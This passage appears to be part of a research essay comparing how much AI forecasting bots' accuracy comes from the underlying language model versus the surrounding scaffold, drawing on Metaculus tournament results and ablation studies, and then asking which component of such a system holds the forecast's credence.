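Metaculus does not claim that any particular part explains the bot's win. To find out which parts matter, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

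### The same scaffold with different models

Metaculus comes close to this with its own 65 bots, which all use the same prompt. When it scored them only against each other, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort did best, averaging 11.3 peer points per question. The average bot in this comparison scores about zero, so GPT-5.1's lead is about what a bot would get by giving the actual outcome 67% when a typical bot gave it 60%.

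The order near the top is uncertain because the twelfth-ranked bot, which averaged 5.9, has a confidence interval that overlaps with the leader's. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at high effort, barely ahead of the much older o3 at 8.5.

Reasoning effort is also hard to assign to either the model or the scaffold, because the builder chooses how long the model reasons. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at high effort and 6.5 at its ordinary setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. These gaps could be due to chance, but they are about as large as the gap between first and fourth place.

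Alur and colleagues swapped six models into the AIA Forecaster, leaving out the supervising model that reviews the runs. They scored each version on 1,610 past questions from liquid prediction markets.

| Underlying model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1195 |
| o3 | 0.1242 |
| Qwen-32b | 0.1404 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1412 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1485 |

Claude's first place is doubtful. Its training data ran to March 2025 and the earliest questions were dated January 1, 2025, so the data may have included some of the answers. Its small lead over o3 could also be due to chance (p = 0.16).

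The rest of the ranking is odd because GPT-5 came out after o3 but did much worse, finishing slightly behind a small open model. Bridgewater used o3 as its default, so the developers may have unintentionally shaped the prompts and search tools to suit it. In that case, the table partly measures how well each model fits a scaffold built around o3.

Still, the choice of model made a large difference. From best to worst, the scores span 0.029. On the same questions, o3 alone scored 0.1324 and the complete AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, so the whole scaffold improved o3 by only 0.007. (The complete system also did slightly worse than the version without a supervisor, at 0.1242, so the supervisor did not clearly help on these questions.)

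### The same model with different scaffolds

For a long time, a plain bot with a strong model could beat nearly all the elaborate ones. The best of Metaculus's own bots placed 4th in the third quarter of 2024, then 6th, 1st and 2nd in the next three tournaments, and 10th in fall 2025. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten, and only the GPT-5.1 bot reached the top twenty.

After the plain o1 bot won in early 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded in an analysis for Metaculus that the underlying model mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure added marginal gains. But they noted that most entrants had avoided o1 because of its cost. The plain bot may have won because it had a better model than its rivals, so its win is weak evidence about how much a good scaffold could have helped o1. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model, and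 differences between scaffolds began to appear.

The fall in the rankings exaggerates the change, though, because the plain bots faced 34 outside bot makers in early 2025 and 111 outside bots in spring 2026. The GPT-5.1 bot finished between 12th and 20th out of 111, which is proportionally like finishing between 4th and 6th out of 34. The outside bot makers may also owe some of their lead to better models, since they could switch to newer ones mid-season.

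Peer scores measure the gap better than ranks do, but only within one field of competitors. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 against all 173 bots, and the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 against Metaculus's other bots. These averages can't be compared because a peer score depends on the rivals' forecasts. A bot that gives the actual outcome 70% scores about 15 points against rivals who typically gave it 60%, and about 34 against rivals who gave it 50%. When two bots compete in the same field and answer the same questions, the field's average cancels out, so their scores can be compared.

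In early 2025, an outside entry called twsummerbot used GPT-4o, as did Metaculus's plain bot, but twsummerbot let the model decide which tools to call. It averaged +5.5 and the plain bot −5.5. This 11-point gap is like giving the actual outcome 67% instead of 60%, and it equals GPT-5.1's lead over a typical Metaculus bot a year later. However, Wilson and Bash picked out twsummerbot because it stood out, and most of the other prize winners did not beat their plain equivalents by nearly as much. Twsummerbot also answered only 263 of the 424 questions.

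For fall 2025, Metaculus (2026) estimates that the top five scaffolded bots beat the matching plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus puts the value of a good scaffold at around nine months of model progress, though the range implies about six months to a year. These were the five best bots, and their scores probably reflect luck as well as skill, so a typical scaffold is worth less.

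Astral Codex Ten notes that the nine-month estimate is about nine months old and reports that several people in the field think it is too low. The size of the lead also depends on what counts as a plain model. If developers build better search and longer reasoning into their models, some of what the scaffold now does will become part of the model.

### What search and supervision add

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster's components more systematically. They tried two search services, each in two ways. In one version, the model wrote roughly three queries at the start and got all the results at once. In the other, which they call agentic, it could read the results and then search again. The table shows Brier scores on past ForecastBench questions. Without any search, the score was 0.1230.

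| Search service | Queries written at the start | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Search-A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| Search-B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

Letting the model search again improved the score by 0.0034 with either service, and using the better service improved it by about 0.0042 with either method. The two benefits add up, so it makes sense here to say how much each contributed. Search-B with queries written only at the start barely beat no search at all, which may explain why earlier researchers found search useless.

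In the live test of August 2025, search improved the system's score 29 times as much as it had on the old ForecastBench questions. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is much worse than always saying 50%. OpenAI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as May 2024, so the model was only about two months out of date for the ForecastBench questions but more than a year for the live ones. Markets that close within days may also be unusually sensitive to the latest news. How much of a bot's accuracy comes from search therefore varies from test to test.

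Adding another model to review the runs does not always help. On ForecastBench, the plain average of ten runs scored 0.1140 (lower is better). When a reviewing model read all ten and wrote its own forecast, the score was 0.1168. When it picked the best of the ten instead, the score was 0.1191, hardly better than choosing a run at random (0.1199). Alur and colleagues found that the reviewing models gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

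Their supervisor, which searches for facts to settle disagreements between the runs, scored 0.1125, better than the average. It also gave a confidence level for each change, and the software used the new forecast only when confidence was high and otherwise kept the average. Murphy tried a similar supervisor with the BLF agent and found that it did worse than a simple average, so a supervisor evidently does not improve every system.

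### What winning bots have in common

Metaculus's fall 2025 survey covers features that nobody has tested in an experiment. Bots that used more research services tended to score higher (r = 0.42). Prize winners used an average of 1.75 services, compared with 1.00 for other respondents. With 39 responses, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65.

Winners also made more calls to language models, typically about 28 per question against 7 for the others. About a third of winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the other respondents did. Only 38% of winners capped extreme forecasts, but those who did tended to score higher than other winners (r = 0.48), as did those who calculated base rates rigorously (r = 0.38).

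These correlations don't show what would happen if a builder added a feature. Someone who pays for three research services probably also fixes bugs quickly and uses the best model. The survey also asked about many features, so some will correlate with success by chance. Hours of work did not predict the score (r = 0.08), which is some evidence that the features don't merely reflect effort. Money could still explain part of the pattern, since the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question and the bottom half spent $0.50.

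The result about research is the most credible, because the AIA experiments also show that better search helps. But Metaculus ran bots with different search services over three seasons and found that no service was consistently best. Using several services probably helps because each finds things that the others miss.

### A scaffold that helps one model and not another

A scaffold's effect on accuracy can depend on the model, so a bot's accuracy can't always be split into a contribution from each, as Murphy's results show. He ran three models with and without BLF's running summary of the evidence, on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The table shows the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

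| Underlying model | Without the summary | With the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | −0.4 |

GPT-5.4 has the best score without the summary and the worst score with it. The gaps between models are small in both conditions and may be luck. The difference in how much the summary helped is unlikely to be luck, because the confidence intervals for the two Gemini models lie well above the one for GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why the summary failed to help GPT-5.4. Perhaps that model already tracks the evidence well enough in its own reasoning.

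Suppose a builder switches from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro and also adds the summary, gaining 2.9 points in total. If she changes the model first, the new model contributes −0.1 points and the summary +3.0. If she adds the summary first, it contributes +2.0 and the new model +0.9. Both accounts are correct, so the model's share of the gain depends on the order of the changes.

### An experiment to divide the credit

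A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several features, would measure how much the model and its search method each affect the forecasts. Researchers could take three underlying models and give each one no search, queries written at the start, or agentic search. Each of the nine versions would answer the same 400 live questions ten times, at the same moment, with market prices blocked.

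The researchers could test averaging and a final correction on the stored forecasts, without new runs. They could also have a supervisor review each set of ten forecasts. The whole experiment would take 36,000 runs. Murphy spent about $250 on 2,000 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at that rate the experiment would cost about $4,500, not including the supervisor.

For model m and scaffold s, they would then fit

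B(m, s) = μ + a(m) + b(s) + c(m, s),

where B is the Brier score, μ is the overall average, a is the effect of the model, b is the effect of the scaffold, and c is whatever depends on the particular combination. Using the same questions for every version is essential. Murphy found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores across 12 versions of his system, while differences between the versions accounted for only 2.7%.

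By the same formula, the summary accounts for 49% of the variation among the six scores in Murphy's comparison, the models for 7%, and the combinations for 44%. Some of that variation is noise, and the percentages would be different with other models. All three of Murphy's models were strong, and including GPT-4o would almost certainly have made the models' share much larger. Any claim that a bot's accuracy comes mostly from the model or mostly from the scaffold therefore depends on which models and scaffolds were compared.

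Knowing exactly how much each part of a system contributes to its accuracy would not show which part holds the credence. A birdwatcher with poor eyesight may identify 95% of birds with her glasses and 30% without them. The glasses account for most of her success, but she is the one who believes that the bird is a wren. Similarly, the AIA Forecaster did better than always saying 50% on live questions only when it could search, but a search index holds no credences about those questions. Without search, o3 may still have had genuine credences that were badly out of date.

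Murphy also scored a program that uses no language model. It repeats the market price on market questions and gives the historical base rate on dataset questions. Its Brier Index was 69.9, compared with 73.3 for the complete BLF system and 70.8 for Cassi's. A program that cannot hold beliefs can therefore achieve most of what is needed to score well on these questions.

### Numbers that no model wrote

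In some bots, the submitted probability comes from a step that makes it hard to assign to any model.

The bot nostreambot, which placed 11th in spring 2026, normally submits the median forecast of models from several companies. Its developer includes Grok partly because Grok's errors differ from those of the other models. The medians can be incoherent even when each model's forecasts are coherent. Suppose one model gives three candidates 70%, 20% and 10%, a second gives them 10%, 70% and 20%, and a third gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. Each model's forecasts add up to 100%, but the median for each candidate is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%. Metaculus rescales medians on multiple-choice questions when it combines forecasts into a team, but nothing rescales them when the candidates appear in separate yes-or-no questions.

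Means avoid this problem, but a mean can move by the wrong amount after new evidence even when each model updates correctly. Suppose two models give an event 20% and 80%, and then both learn something that doubles the odds. They should move to 33% and 89%, which raises their mean from 50% to 61%. A single forecaster who started at 50% should move to 67% on the same evidence.

Sometimes a conventional program calculates the probability. BLF bypasses the language model on questions from the economic and weather database DBnomics and submits the output of a statistical program that bases its forecast on similar past cases. Murphy added this program because the model struggled with seasonal data such as temperatures. The model plays no part in producing these forecasts, so they are not its credences.

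The answer is less clear when an agent writes such a program itself, runs it and reports the 81% it returns. The model chose the method and could have rejected the result. People often adopt credences this way, as when an engineer calculates the chance that a bridge will fail. Whether the model has done the same depends on whether it would notice a bad result. To test this, researchers could secretly make the program return 3% for the chance that a day in July will be warmer than a day in January. If the model looks for the bug instead of reporting 3%, it has its own estimate and isn't just passing on the program's output.

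Bugs in the scaffold can also make the submitted number differ from the model's forecast. Metaculus reports that nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, though the model's own forecast may have been good.

When another model revises the forecast, the final number still comes from a model, but not necessarily the one that did the research. The reconciler that Yuan and colleagues trained treats GPT-5.1's reasoning as evidence, so the revised probability belongs to the reconciler, if it belongs to any model. The AIA Forecaster uses its supervisor's probability when the supervisor is confident and the average of ten runs otherwise. Within the same tournament, its forecast can therefore be one model's probability on one question and an average on another.

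Then the software multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns a probability of 75% into 87%. The system submits the 87% without passing it to any model.

### Who could hold the credence?

Perhaps only the underlying model can hold a credence. It is the only component that can connect a court ruling to a procurement decision and then answer a question about gasoline. The rest of the bot fetches text and does arithmetic. On this view, the scaffold is like a forecaster's library and calculator, and a submitted number is a credence only if it matches the model's own.

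It is hard to attribute the probability to the model because "the model" may refer to too many things at once. The same model gave 28% in one run on the WorldAtlas question and a much higher number in others. Shanahan's point that a bare language model is only a function also applies. A defender of this view can say that each run holds its own credence for the few minutes it lasts. That fits the variation between runs, but it does not account for the number the tournament scores, which is usually a combination of runs.

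On another view, the credence belongs to the whole system. A credence guides its holder's choices, and in systems that bet on prediction markets, software may set the stake using the final, corrected number. If the system buys at 80 cents because its final probability is 87%, then the 87% guides its choice, even though no model wrote that number. A belief also doesn't have to be stored in one place. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can serve a man with Alzheimer's disease as memory serves other people, and so can hold some of his beliefs.

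A version of BLF resembles that man. It throws away its old search results and keeps only the latest result and its written summary, so whatever it learned several searches ago affects its forecast only through the summary. It would be arbitrary to count the model as the believer and leave out the summary. In Murphy's small test, this version scored 2.4 points higher than the version that kept everything, though the difference could be luck.

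If the probability belongs to the system, it is hard to decide where the system ends. The developer of nostreambot reviews its biggest misses every month, so a system that includes everything that shapes its forecasts would include him. A reasonable limit is to count only the parts that operate while the bot answers a question, but that limit is a convention.

The question may also have no answer for some systems. The average of twenty opinion polls is useful and may be very accurate, but it is a summary of other people's answers and not itself anyone's belief. A median across models from different companies seems similar, especially in a tournament, where nothing else in the bot depends on the result. The individual runs may still have credences, just as the voters in the polls have opinions.

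Each view seems right about a different kind of bot. If a bot calls one model once and submits its answer unchanged, the credence, if there is one, belongs to that run of the model. If a trading system bases every decision on its corrected probability, the credence more plausibly belongs to the system. Most successful tournament bots fall between these cases, and the view that the question has no answer fits them best.

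Researchers could test the whole-system view by repeating Smolin and Wilder's experiment on a complete bot. They would ask it for probabilities and decisions about the same events, then check whether one number per event explains both. A bot that turns 75% into 87% in its last line of code would probably fail. It would submit 87% but reject paying 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, because the correction applies only to its stated probabilities. The builder could fix this by having the software calculate decisions from the corrected number, but tournaments only ask for forecasts, so builders have had no reason to do it.
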